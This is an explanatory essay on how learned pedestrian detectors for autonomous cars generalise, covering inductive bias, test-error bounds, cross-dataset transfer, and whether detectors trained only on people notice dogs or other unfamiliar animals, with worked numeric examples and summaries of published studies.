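Real training works the same way on a larger scale. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) trained seven copies of YOLOv7, a later relative of the detector in Apollo, on different mixtures of real and computer-generated street scenes. They started each copy with random parameters and ran it through its images 50 times in batches of 16. With 8,000 images, every parameter would be changed slightly 25,000 times.

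People still have to supply the labels. CASTAC's *What Drives Research in Self-driving Cars?*, an account of fieldwork among people who build such cars, mentions a researcher who labelled 3,000 pictures of cars by himself. He called the work "inhumane" and would not give it to students.

### What the layers respond to

The first layers of an image network usually learn to respond to edges and patches of colour. For example, a filter of three by three parameters, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, detects vertical edges. Where the brightness changes from 40 on the left to 200 on the right, the filter gives 3 × 160, or 480. On a plain wall it gives 0. Training tends to produce filters like this because they help to lower the loss.

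Later layers take the outputs of earlier ones as their input, so the network goes roughly from edges to parts to whole figures. A pair of upright edges a short distance apart may be a leg, and two legs below a wider shape may be the lower half of a person. The stages are seldom this neatly separated, and a single unit may respond to several things that look unrelated to us.

A detector that responds to parts of the body can recognise strangers because it doesn't need to have seen each combination of parts. Suppose the training images contain 20 kinds of legs, 20 kinds of upper body and 20 kinds of head. These can make up 8,000 different figures. A red coat and a blue one differ in colour in the first layers but have much the same outline, so the later layers receive nearly the same input. A person's gait can help in a similar way, but only if the detector receives several frames or a measured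 speed, because a single photograph shows only a stance, such as legs apart in mid-stride.

The network's design also helps. Many image networks are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters at every position. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a convolutional network as a more general network with some parameters removed and others forced to be equal. What the network learns about a leg on the left pavement therefore also applies on the right.

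Some evidence suggests that today's detectors rely on legs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on photographs containing 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Hidden hips, knees and ankles increased misses more than hidden heads or arms did. With a score threshold of 0.5, the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed about 8 percent of people overall. Its miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher when a person's right knee was hidden than when it was visible. For the right wrist, the difference was 5.2 points. This isn't proof, since someone whose knees are behind a parked car usually has more of their body hidden than someone with a hand in a pocket.

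The detectors also missed people more often when their legs were parallel, their elbows were straight, or their bodies were side-on to the camera. Rarity does not explain all of these misses, since three quarters of the people in the photographs had straight elbows. The side-on misses are the most worrying, because drivers usually see people crossing the road from the side.

### Three rules that fit the same examples

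The detector with two measurements can also show what training examples leave undecided. Here is a complete training set for it.

| Object | Height-to-width ratio | Speed across the lane (m/s) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2.5 | 1.4 | pedestrian |
| Person | 2.2 | 1.2 | pedestrian |
| Person | 2.8 | 1.0 | pedestrian |
| Litter bin | 1.2 | 0 | background |
| Parked car | 0.5 | 0 | background |
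| Bush | 0.9 | 0 | background |

The rules "ratio above 1.7" and "speed above 0.5" both get all six right. The first concerns shape and the second concerns movement, and you can't tell from the table which is correct.

One well-known way for a learning method to choose a line is to pick the one that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, which is essentially what the support vector machine in Dalal and Triggs's detector does. If each object is a point on a chart, with ratio along the bottom and speed up the side, the closest pair from opposite groups is the bin at (1.2, 0) and the person at (2.2, 1.2). They differ by 1.0 in ratio and 1.2 in speed, so the distance between them is √(1.0² + 1.2²), or about 1.56. No line separating them can be more than half that distance, 0.78, from both. The line that achieves this passes through the midpoint between them, (1.7, 0.6), at right angles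 to the line joining them.

Every point on a line at right angles to that route has the same value of ratio + 1.2 × speed. At the midpoint this value is 1.7 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 2.42, so the rule is

ratio + 1.2 × speed greater than 2.42

The other two people score 4.18 and 4.00, and the bush and the car score 0.9 and 0.5. All four are further from the line than the closest pair, so they don't narrow the gap. The two simpler rules leave gaps of only 0.5 on either side.

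All three rules are perfect on the training examples, but they disagree about new objects:

| New object | Ratio, speed | Ratio above 1.7 | Speed above 0.5 | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult standing in the lane | 2.6, 0 | pedestrian | background | pedestrian (2.60) |
| Wheelchair user crossing | 1.4, 1.1 | background | pedestrian | pedestrian (2.72) |
| Signpost | 8.0, 0 | pedestrian | background | pedestrian (8.00) |

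The widest-gap rule does best here, although it mistakes a signpost for a person. The three rules would also disagree about a running dog.

Engineers call a learning method's preference among rules that fit the data equally well its inductive bias. Without one, the examples would imply nothing about any other object. The bias may depend on choices that seem trivial, such as the units of measurement. If the engineer records speed in kilometres per hour, the same people move at 5.04, 4.32 and 3.6, and the bin and the slowest person become the closest pair. Converted back to metres per second, the widest-gap rule is now ratio + 8.1 × speed greater than 6.05. It still classifies all six examples correctly, but the change of units alone means that it no longer detects the adult standing in the lane.

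In a neural network, the bias comes from the layout of the layers, the starting values, the size of the training steps and many other factors. Nobody can read the chosen rule off the parameters as we can here. A researcher in the CASTAC account gave this as a reason to distrust machine learning: "You don't know what it learns".

### What a test score guarantees

Engineers can still measure how often the detector is wrong without knowing its rule, and a result from probability theory, Hoeffding's inequality, says how far to trust the measurement. Suppose the detector either gets a test image right or gets it wrong. Its true error is the share it would get wrong over the whole distribution that the images come from. With *n* independent test images, the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by *ε* or more is at most

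2 × e^(−2*nε*²)

Setting this to 0.05, for 95 percent confidence, gives *ε* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*), which is 0.043 for 1,000 images and 0.014 for 10,000. A detector that fails on 80 out of 1,000 test images therefore has a true error between 3.7 and 12.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With 800 failures out of 10,000, the range is 6.6 to 9.4 percent. The inequality holds for any detector, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

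The 4.3-point margin of error holds only if the engineers choose the detector before they look at its test results. If they test 100 detectors on the same 1,000 images and keep the best, they need a margin of 6.4 points to cover all 100.

The images must also be independent, and successive frames from a moving car are not, because they often show the same people. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) counts 13,674 labelled people in the Caltech collection, ten hours of video from Los Angeles, but only 1,273 different individuals. The margin would be 1.2 points for 13,674 independent cases, but it is 3.8 for 1,273, and even that is too small if many of them were walking down the same street in the same light.

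Above all, future cases have to come from the same distribution as the test images. The calculation no longer applies if the car moves to another city or gets a new camera.

### Networks that can memorise

A test can show that a detector generalises without explaining why. For a long time, the usual explanation was that a good model is too limited to fit arbitrary data. A straight line can't pass close to all of a hundred randomly scattered points, so if a line passes close to every point in a dataset that size, the data probably follow a real pattern.

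Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that this could not be the explanation for neural networks. They trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It labelled all the training images and 86 percent of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so one dog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". With the same settings, the same network again matched every training label, but it got only 9.8 percent of the test images right, about what guessing would give.

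So the network could memorise the whole training set, yet with the real labels it learned something that worked on new images. Engineers often discourage memorising with measures such as showing the network randomly cropped copies of the images or penalising large parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that using both raised the test score only slightly, from 86 percent to 89. Something else had to account for most of the difference between 86 and 10.

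Wilson argues that there was never much of a mystery. A model can be flexible enough to fit noise and still prefer simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial, a formula built from powers of a number, that goes up to the 150th power and has a penalty that grows with the power. It fits a straight line to points that lie on one, because using higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the points are random, it uses the higher powers and passes through every one.

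The theory Wilson prefers measures a trained model's simplicity by the size in bits of the smallest file that can hold it. If a model makes no errors on *n* training examples and fits into *k* bits, its true error is, with high probability, at most about √(*k* × ln 2 / 2*n*). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a network that made no errors on them and compressed to 5,000 bits would, with high probability, have a true error of at most about 19 percent. If the labels were instead chosen at random from ten categories, each would take about 3.3 bits to record, and almost no set of 50,000 would fit into much less than 166,000 bits. The formula then gives a limit of 107 percent, which correctly guarantees nothing.

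This seems to explain well why a network that can memorise may still generalise. It explains less fully why training finds a compressible solution when one exists. The earlier condition also still applies, since the bound does not cover examples from a different distribution.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and 20 with one shared set of random labels, starting each from different random parameters. The networks trained on true labels mostly gave the same predictions for new images. The memorising networks, trained on random labels, gave the same predictions for the training images, but their predictions for new images conflicted while becoming more and more confident.

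This result is relevant to the two-measurement example, in which three rules fitted equally well. With real labels, the structure of the images and the bias of the training method together seem strong enough to lead different networks to roughly the same answers, whereas with random labels the answers depend on the starting values. The networks may still agree on a wrong answer, because all 20 have the same bias. The new images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks would still agree about something very different.

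When a network memorises arbitrary facts about images, it can also learn what the images have in common, rather than simply storing each answer separately. Attri and Guth found that in larger training sets, a network needed to see each image fewer times before it had learned the labels, even when the labels were random. They don't know why. According to *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), networks trained on random labels with altered copies of each image still learn useful features in most of their layers, and only the last layers fit the random labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attaches probes, small additional classifiers, to the inner layers of networks trained on shuffled labels, to look for outputs that generalise better to the true labels.

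### Other cities and other cameras

Training a detector on one collection of street images and testing it on another shows directly what happens when the distribution changes. Hasan and colleagues did this with Caltech and with CityPersons, which covers 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. They measured the percentage of pedestrians missed, averaged over settings that allow between one false report per hundred images and one per image. They counted only people who were reasonably large in the image and mostly visible.

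| Detector | Caltech test, trained on Caltech | Caltech test, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons test, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons test, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| BGCNet | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |

Every detector did worse on images from a dataset it wasn't trained on. Those trained in Los Angeles missed around 40 percent of the people in the European images, though both the people and the streets were ordinary. The drop was much smaller for detectors trained on the European images and tested on the Los Angeles ones. CityPersons, the European dataset, has over 19,000 different people in its training images, compared with 1,273 in Caltech, the Los Angeles dataset, and it covers a wider range of places.

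CSP and BGCNet are specialised pedestrian detectors, while the two R-CNNs are designed to detect any kind of object. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the specialists are too closely tailored to the collections people usually test them on, partly because some assume the same ratio of height to width for every person. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), a follow-up, reaches the same conclusion. But part of the difference comes from the underlying networks. When Hasan and colleagues gave CSP the same underlying network as Cascade R-CNN and trained both on CityPersons, the gap on Caltech shrank from 3.3 points to 1.3. A gap that small may not mean much, because the random starting values alone change the scores. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) tests 44 detectors, eleven for each of four designs, and finds that the designs' margins of error overlap.

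The evidence about training data is stronger. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN first on a large mixture of surveillance and street images and then on EuroCity Persons, a collection from 31 cities in 12 countries. Without training on CityPersons, the detector missed 9.7 percent of the people in that dataset, compared with 11.2 percent for a version trained on it. On Caltech, it missed 2.5 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for a version trained on Caltech. A detector trained on sufficiently varied images can therefore do better in an unfamiliar city than one trained there.

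A newer comparison also finds that transfer can be very lopsided. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained the same Faster R-CNN design on each of four collections and scored it from 0 to 1 on every category that the collections shared. Two of them consist of driving scenes: Cityscapes, the source of the CityPersons images, and BDD100K, which includes night, rain and snow. A detector trained on BDD100K scored 0.275 on Cityscapes, not far below its 0.298 at home. One trained on Cityscapes scored 0.402 at home and 0.025 on BDD100K. (One passage of the paper reverses the direction of these transfers, but its tables and abstract fit this reading.)

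Some of these losses may come from the labels rather than the detectors. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that Caltech's labels include people sitting down, and even people walking in an enclosed corridor above the street, as pedestrians. A detector trained on another collection may miss them and score lower as a result. Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether differences in category names also lowered scores by accepting names that were close in meaning. The score from Cityscapes to BDD100K rose only from 0.025 to 0.040, so different names explain little of that drop. This test cannot correct for people who are labelled in one collection but not in the other.

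A change of sensor can matter even more with laser scanners. When Bhowmick and colleagues compared detectors across collections, the change reduced the performance of detectors using laser readings more than that of detectors using camera images.

### A pedestrian on a pogo stick

All these tests showed the detectors fairly ordinary people in unfamiliar places. In July 2018, a reporter for The Verge asked Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and investor in self-driving companies, whether a self-driving car could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if it had never seen one. Ng replied that many teams' cars could probably do so at a pedestrian crossing, but that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. He said the industry should work with the government to ask people to be lawful and considerate, rather than build AI to solve the pogo stick problem.

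Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher and former MIT professor, quoted these remarks in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He said he hoped that Ng had not really made them, and attributed them to a "Professor Confused". He complained that the industry had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and was now asking everybody on those streets to change their behaviour. He wrote that if that were possible, we could end drunk driving today by asking people to obey the law.

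Ng stood by the general idea a month later in the Los Angeles Times (2018), comparing self-driving cars to railways, where most people have learned not to stand on the tracks. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, replied that Ng was changing the goal to make the job easier.

Brooks did not dispute that a car might recognise the rider, and Ng's guess is plausible given what we know about training. Someone on a pogo stick still has a head, arms, a torso and an upright outline. If the rider has a ratio of 3.0 and drifts across the lane at 0.3 metres per second, the widest-gap rule gives 3.36 and classifies the rider as a pedestrian, while the speed rule misses them. But a rider's legs are parallel, and the detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested missed people with parallel legs more often. Neither Ng nor Brooks cited a test.

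Ng's distinction between the crossing and the highway also makes sense for a learned detector. According to the Los Angeles Times, road markings and traffic lights make the software more likely to identify a pedestrian. Many people in training images are on or near crossings, so a network may learn to use the stripes as evidence of a person, which helps at a crossing but can mislead elsewhere. A person in the middle of a highway is in far more danger than one at a crossing, and the detector would have to recognise that person without the stripes.

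Even if a detector gives the rider a high score in every frame, the car still has to predict where the next bounce will land. One of Brooks's readers commented that the hardest problem for self-driving cars is anticipating what other people will do.

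## Will a detector trained only on people notice a dog?

A pedestrian detector has no correct label for a dog, though it does have one for an unusual pedestrian, such as someone on a pogo stick. A closed-set detector can output only the categories in its training labels or "background", so it either misses the dog or reports a person.

If the detector misses the dog, the rest of the software treats that stretch of road as empty, and the car drives on unless another component, such as a geometric rule, reports an obstacle. If the detector mistakes the dog for a person, the car brakes, which is much better for the dog. The wrong label can still cause trouble later, because the code that predicts movement will assign a walking pace to an animal that can cross a lane in under a second.

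An open-set detector can also report an object that belongs to no trained category, but someone has to decide how the car should respond. Slowing down while the sensors gather more readings is a reasonable compromise between ignoring the object, which could be a dog, and braking hard for what may be only a plastic bag.

The usual story is true only if the detector reliably classifies the dog as a person, or as part of some broader category that includes both people and dogs.

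### The small detector meets a dog

The two-measurement detector is simple enough that we can work out on paper how it would classify a dog. Its widest-gap rule was ratio + 1.2 × speed > 2.42. With speed in kilometres per hour, the refitted rule is 1.6 × ratio + 3.6 × speed > 9.68. A labrador 60 centimetres high and 75 long has a height-to-width ratio of 0.8 from the side and about 2.4 from the front.

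| Dog | Ratio, speed (m/s) | Ratio above 1.7 | Speed above 0.5 | Widest gap, m/s (limit 2.42) | Widest gap, km/h (limit 9.68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running across | 0.8, 2.0 | background | pedestrian | pedestrian (3.20) | pedestrian (27.20) |
| Walking across | 0.8, 1.0 | background | pedestrian | background (2.00) | pedestrian (14.24) |
| Standing side-on | 0.8, 0 | background | background | background (0.80) | background (1.28) |
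| Standing, facing the car | 2.4, 0 | pedestrian | background | background (2.40) | background (3.84) |

All four rules classified every training example correctly, but only the speed rule and the refitted widest-gap rule agree about all four dogs. The first widest-gap rule classifies the dog as a pedestrian only once it reaches about 1.35 metres per second. If the dog walks into the road and starts running a second later, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres before the detector reports anything.

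The refitted rule also detects the walking dog, but it misses an adult standing in the lane. The engineer who chose kilometres per hour was not thinking about dogs or people standing still. Because the training examples include no dogs, whether the detector notices one depends on side effects of choices like this.

### When there are dogs in the training images

Real street photographs sometimes contain dogs. Suppose the engineer adds a seventh example to the training set, a dog with a ratio of 0.8 running at 2.0 metres per second. The labels mark only people, so the dog counts as background.

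The old line no longer works, because it puts this dog on the pedestrian side. On the chart of ratio against speed, the edge of the background group nearest to the people is now the straight line from the litter bin at (1.2, 0) to the dog at (0.8, 2.0). The widest gap runs parallel to that edge, which gives the rule

ratio + 0.2 × speed greater than 1.82

One unlabelled dog has made speed much weaker evidence of a person. The running dog now scores 1.20 and the walking dog 1.00, so the detector flags neither. A dog seen from the side would have to cross at more than 5.1 metres per second to count as a pedestrian. The new rule also misses the crossing wheelchair user, whom the old rule detected, because they now score only 1.62.

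The more dogs the training photographs contain, the more often training penalises the detector for responding to one. A car whose detector was trained on photographs without dogs would therefore be more likely to brake for a dog by accident.

*Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) reports the same effect in a neural network. The experiment removed a random tenth of the labels from a training set and tracked how often the detector found the objects whose labels were missing. The network first learned to find these objects from labelled examples of the same kind. Then, each time it trained on an image containing one, the penalty for a "false" detection lowered the detection rate for that object. The labelled examples kept raising the rate again. A pedestrian dataset has no labelled dogs to do this, so training should suppress the detection of dogs more thoroughly.

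Objects outside a dataset's categories are common in driving images. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, used a detector with a much larger vocabulary to look for them in 10,000 test images from BDD100K. They estimated that 1,652 images, about one in six, contained at least one such object. If the training images are similar, the detector is often trained to ignore these objects, though the estimate does not show how many of them were animals.

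In *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran a test that helps separate the effect of this suppression from other causes. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 categories, and trained Faster R-CNN with the labels for only 20 of them. The detector classified each region as object or background, without naming the object. They then measured its recall on the other 60 categories, allowing up to 100 boxes per image and averaging over several standards of how closely a box must fit. Recall was 25.5 percent, and it rose to 28.7 percent when they stopped using objects from those 60 categories as examples of background. So the penalty reduces recall, but the detector still misses most unfamiliar objects without it.

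A detector can also still respond to unlabelled objects after training. In Faster R-CNN, the first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second classifies each region. In preliminary experiments for *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022), the first stage picked out unlabelled objects in the background with high confidence. The first stage may therefore propose a region containing a dog, which the second stage then classifies as background.

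### Confidence about something unfamiliar

A detector can be wrong about a dog and give its answer a high score. Many detectors turn their raw scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. If the raw score is *a* for "pedestrian" and *b* for "background", the formula gives

*p*(pedestrian) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

Only the difference between the two scores affects the percentages. Scores of 1 and −1 give 88 percent for "pedestrian", and so do scores of −4 and −6. The second pair might mean that the object looks very little like a person and even less like the usual background. Softmax discards that information because the two percentages must add up to 100, with none left for "neither". The same arithmetic can just as easily give 88 percent for "background" when the object is a dog.

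The small detector can give a high percentage to an object far from its training examples. We can apply the original widest-gap rule, from before the dog was added to the training set, and use the amount by which an object's score exceeds 2.42 as the difference *a* − *b*. The three people in the training set then get between 77 and 85 percent. The dog running at 2.0 metres per second gets 69 percent, which seems suitably low. But a dog sprinting at 5 metres per second gets 99 percent, more than any of the people. The score rises with distance from the line, and the sprinting dog is far from both the line and the people in the training set.

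*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) was among the first papers to test detectors systematically on objects outside their categories. The detectors had learned the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs that includes cows and horses but no elephants. When shown an elephant, one of them, Faster R-CNN, reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with a score of 0.93.

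Several detector designs can mistake an unfamiliar object for a known one. Some early detectors had no background category, so the percentages for the known categories had to add up to 100 even for a patch of grass. Faster R-CNN added background as another option. This helps with grass, but a training set can include only a few of the countless kinds of things a detector should reject. RetinaNet scores each category separately, so it can in principle give them all low scores. In practice, it too reported a cow that was not there, with a score of 0.77. Softmax, the function that makes the percentages add up to 100, is therefore only part of the explanation. A detector that scores each category separately still has to score objects unlike any in its training set.

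YOLO detectors first estimate whether a region contains any known object and then classify it. Dhamija and colleagues found that the first estimate was also high for many unknown objects, and suggested treating it as a sign of any object, known or not. This is consistent with the first stage of Faster R-CNN, which also picked out unlabelled objects.

Later detectors also make confident mistakes. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (Han, 2022) shows Faster R-CNN confidently reporting a zebra as a horse. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the newer YOLOv10 gave scores of up to 0.78 to false detections in a picture of sheep.

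### Missed, or mistaken for a person?

Memorable errors, such as an elephant labelled "cow", can make misnaming seem like a detector's usual response to an unfamiliar object. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured how often detectors misname such objects and how often they report nothing. They checked two large photograph collections by hand and removed every image that contained something from the detectors' training categories, which left 7,767 images of unfamiliar objects.

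For each labelled object in these images, they checked whether any of the detector's boxes matched it. A box matched if its overlap with the object's box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered together. If no box matched, the detector had ignored the object. Otherwise, it had either given the object one of the categories it was trained on or, using an added method for flagging unfamiliar things, marked it as unknown.

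On average, the detectors gave no detection for most of the objects. Among the objects most similar to the training categories, such as a fox for a detector trained on dogs, the flagging methods correctly marked about 14 percent as unknown. For detectors trained on BDD100K's driving scenes, the share was about 3 to 9 percent, depending on the method. The detectors found similar objects more often, but were also more likely to assign them to a trained category. They usually reported nothing for very different objects.

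The driving detectors may have done worse here than they would on a street. Most of the test photographs look nothing like the view from a car, so both the objects and their surroundings differed from the training images. On an ordinary road, only the dog would differ. The results also depend on the minimum score at which a detector reports an object. Engineers usually set this minimum to suit the trained categories, and Montoya and colleagues point out that the detectors would report more unknown objects if it were lower.

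To a person, dogs and pedestrians are both living things that walk about in streets, but a detector has only the patterns it learned in training, so it may not treat them as similar. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who showed about 1,000 photographs of horses to a detector trained on BDD100K. It reported more than 1,000 pedestrians. Cattle and monkeys caused the same mistake. This supports the usual story, since a car with that detector would probably brake for many horses. However, horses are much bigger than dogs, and the number of reports does not show how many of the animals the detector found.

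Some reports may be caused by the background rather than the animal. Wu and colleagues mapped which parts of an image contributed most to false reports of birds and often found leaves and branches, presumably because the birds in the training photographs sat in trees. Similarly, a detector might report a pedestrian when a dog is on a zebra crossing but report nothing when the same dog is on a country road.

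The design of the detector also makes a large difference. Three detectors learned the same categories from the same dataset, but on 1,000 images of objects resembling the BDD100K categories, YOLOv10 made 701 false reports, Faster R-CNN 2,576 and RT-DETR 3,145. People don't choose a design for how it treats horses, so this is the same problem as with the units of speed, on a larger scale.

Wu and colleagues regard these reports as hallucinations. To remove them, they continued training the detector on 100 of the horse photographs, treating the horses as background. The number of pedestrians it reported in other horse photographs fell from over 1,000 to roughly 300. With 200 training photographs, the total number of false reports fell by more than 80 percent.

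The extra training reduces false detections of people, which counts as a success by the usual way of scoring detectors and would stop a car from braking for a hedge mistaken for a person. But it does not teach the detector to report horses as anything else, so where the detector used to report a horse as a person, it now reports nothing. A car that relied on this detector alone would be more likely to hit a horse after the extra training.

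### Animals in a driving simulator

Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to put animals on the road in front of a car whose vision model had no animals in its training data. The model's recall on the animals was 0 in both simulated towns they tested. Its accuracy was still 93 percent in one town and 94 percent in the other, because few frames had an animal in front of the car and the model was right about all the rest.

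Adding hand-written rules then raised recall to 0.29 in one town and 0.33 in the other, with no false alarms. The rules caught animals that the trained model missed, which is the opposite of the usual story.

The rules detect obstacles from the behaviour of other cars and contain no description of an animal. A driver who sees several cars ahead swerve similarly suspects that something is in the road. A learned model classifies what each nearby car is doing, such as going straight on or changing lane. Ordinary code then looks for groups of at least two cars that do the same thing in about the same place within 20 seconds. If a group changes lane and no junction explains it, the program infers that there is an obstacle that the vision model has missed.

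To save computing time, the program applied the rules to the animals only when the vision model's uncertainty was high. Instead of using softmax, the model produced an amount of evidence for each of its four categories, and its uncertainty was the number of categories divided by the total evidence. A total of 40 gives an uncertainty of 0.1 and a total of 5 gives 0.8, however the evidence is divided among the categories. This measure keeps some of the information that softmax discards, but it was still not reliable enough. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to frames that contained an animal but whose uncertainty was too low to trigger the rules.

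They argue that such rules help because accidents and strange obstacles are rare, so a model may never get enough examples of them, and because engineers often discover the gap only after a crash. People can write a rule without any examples, read the explanation it produces, and correct the rule without retraining the vision model. Kimbrell and colleagues go further and argue that relying too much on machine learning is the main reason no car on the market can drive itself everywhere.

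The experiment is far too small to support that. The two recall figures match 2 frames out of 7 and 2 out of 6, so one frame more or less would change either figure considerably. The experiment also ran entirely in a simulator. The rules depend on other traffic, so they can't help the first car to reach a dog on an empty road. In an earlier test with stopped vehicles in place of animals, the rules scored perfectly, but every frame contained both an obstruction and a group of cars steering round it, so the rules could hardly fail.

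The recall of 0 also needs careful interpretation, because the vision model was not a pedestrian detector. It combined the views of six cameras into a map of the road from above and marked each point as vehicle, drivable area, lane marking or other. It had no category for people, so it could not have labelled an animal as a person, as the detector did with the horses. The experiment shows that a trained model can miss every example of a new kind of obstacle, but it doesn't show how often a pedestrian detector would miss one.

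### Finding objects without naming them

The detectors in these tests learned to separate certain objects from everything else. Kim and colleagues suspected that learning this distinction made a network worse at detecting new kinds of objects, so they replaced the classifiers in both stages of Faster R-CNN with estimates of how well a box fits an object.

The network trains on boxes that overlap a labelled object and learns to predict how well each box fits. The first stage estimates how well a location is centred on the object. The second estimates the overlap between the network's box and the labelled one, again as a share of the area they cover together. Suppose a labelled person's box is 50 pixels wide and 150 high, and the network's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 40 × 150, or 6,000 pixels, and together cover 9,000, so the network should predict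 0.67. The final score is the square root of the product of the two estimates, so 0.80 for centring and 0.67 for overlap give 0.73.

An unlabelled dog standing on its own has almost no effect on this training. The procedure uses only boxes that overlap a labelled object and takes no separate samples of background, so the network gets no penalty for responding to the dog. It learns something like how an object's edges relate to the box around it, and much of that may hold for dogs as well as people.

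Replacing Faster R-CNN's classifiers with estimates of fit raised recall on the 60 categories without labels from 25.5 to 32.7 percent, with 100 boxes per image. When Kim and colleagues put a classifier back into both stages, alongside the new estimates, recall dropped to 26.5 percent. Using fewer background examples did not explain the improvement, since Faster R-CNN got worse when they cut its background examples to almost none. Unlike an estimate of fit, a classifier needs examples of both objects and background.

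The comparison also included MCG, an older method that the paper describes as learning-free. Such methods look for general, hand-chosen signs of an object, such as edges and colour contrasts. MCG found 24.9 percent of the objects in the unseen categories, nearly as many as Faster R-CNN and more than the 20.0 percent that Faster R-CNN's proposal stage found alone. Ordinary training therefore gave little or no advantage over hand-chosen signs for finding objects outside the labelled categories. The advantage appeared only when training no longer involved judging whether each region belonged to a labelled category.

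The difference was larger in a second test, in which Kim and colleagues trained on all 80 COCO categories and tested on pictures of robots' bins full of toys, tape and other clutter. They had labelled all 1,277 objects in the pictures by hand. Most collections are labelled less completely, so a detector loses marks for finding a real object that nobody labelled. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the network without classifiers scored 24.6 and Faster R-CNN 10.7. One kind of mistake was to split an object into parts, such as a cleaning brush into a handle and a head, but this would not matter for a car that had to avoid a dog.

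Ignoring the background altogether during training discards useful examples of regions without objects, since much of the background really is only road and sky. Singh, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background*, first identify which regions of an image are truly background, and then train the network to find no objects there. This training would not penalize the network for detecting a dog, as long as the first step did not mistake the dog for part of the street.

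These results support a weaker version of the usual story, in which a trained network can learn to find objects it has no label for if its designers train it to do so. A recall of 32.7 percent is still low for a car, because it leaves most of the unfamiliar objects without a well-fitting box. Even that recall takes up to 100 boxes per image, far more than a car could brake for. The network also learned from 20 varied categories, including people, boats and potted plants. A network trained only on boxes around pedestrians would have learned from a single, mostly upright kind of object, and might well be biased towards upright objects.

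## How do today's vehicles come to brake for a dog?

Companies that put driverless cars on public roads can do more than train a detector on pedestrians. They can label dogs in their training data, start from a model that has learned about dogs from the web, use sensors that detect a solid object without identifying it, or train a network to copy how people drive. Companies publish little about how they combine these methods, so when a car brakes for a dog, an outsider usually can't tell which part of the system made it brake.

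### Adding dogs to the labels

The simplest remedy is to draw boxes round dogs in the training images and label them "dog", so that the detector learns to find them. Public driving datasets contain few such labels. BDD100K has ten categories, none of them an animal. Cityscapes puts animals in a leftover category along with movable bins and prams. Argoverse 2, a newer American dataset, has a category for dogs.

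The documentation of nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, lists about 1.17 million labelled boxes, of which 787, or roughly one in 1,500, mark animals of any kind. People labelled two frames from each second of driving, so an animal that stayed in view for ten seconds would account for about 20 boxes. If that were typical, the 787 boxes would show only about 40 different animals. The standard nuScenes detection benchmark leaves out the animal category.

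Rarity reduces recall most when a dog is hard to make out. Suppose a detector can't distinguish between 100 small, low shapes far down the road, of which five are dogs and the rest are litter and shadows. It has to give them all the same score *p*, and with the loss described earlier, the average loss is

−0.05 × ln *p* − 0.95 × ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest when *p* is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports none of the five dogs, even though it has learned the correct probability from the labels. Engineers can make each dog count 20 times in the loss, which raises the best value of *p* to 100/195, or 0.51. The detector then reports all five dogs, but it also reports 95 other things as dogs. A nearby dog in good light is easier to detect because few other things on a road look like it, but the network still needs enough examples to learn the difference.

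Rarity also makes recall hard to measure. If the test set contains 20 independent dogs and the detector finds 16, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 30 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, so the true recall could be between 50 and 100 percent.

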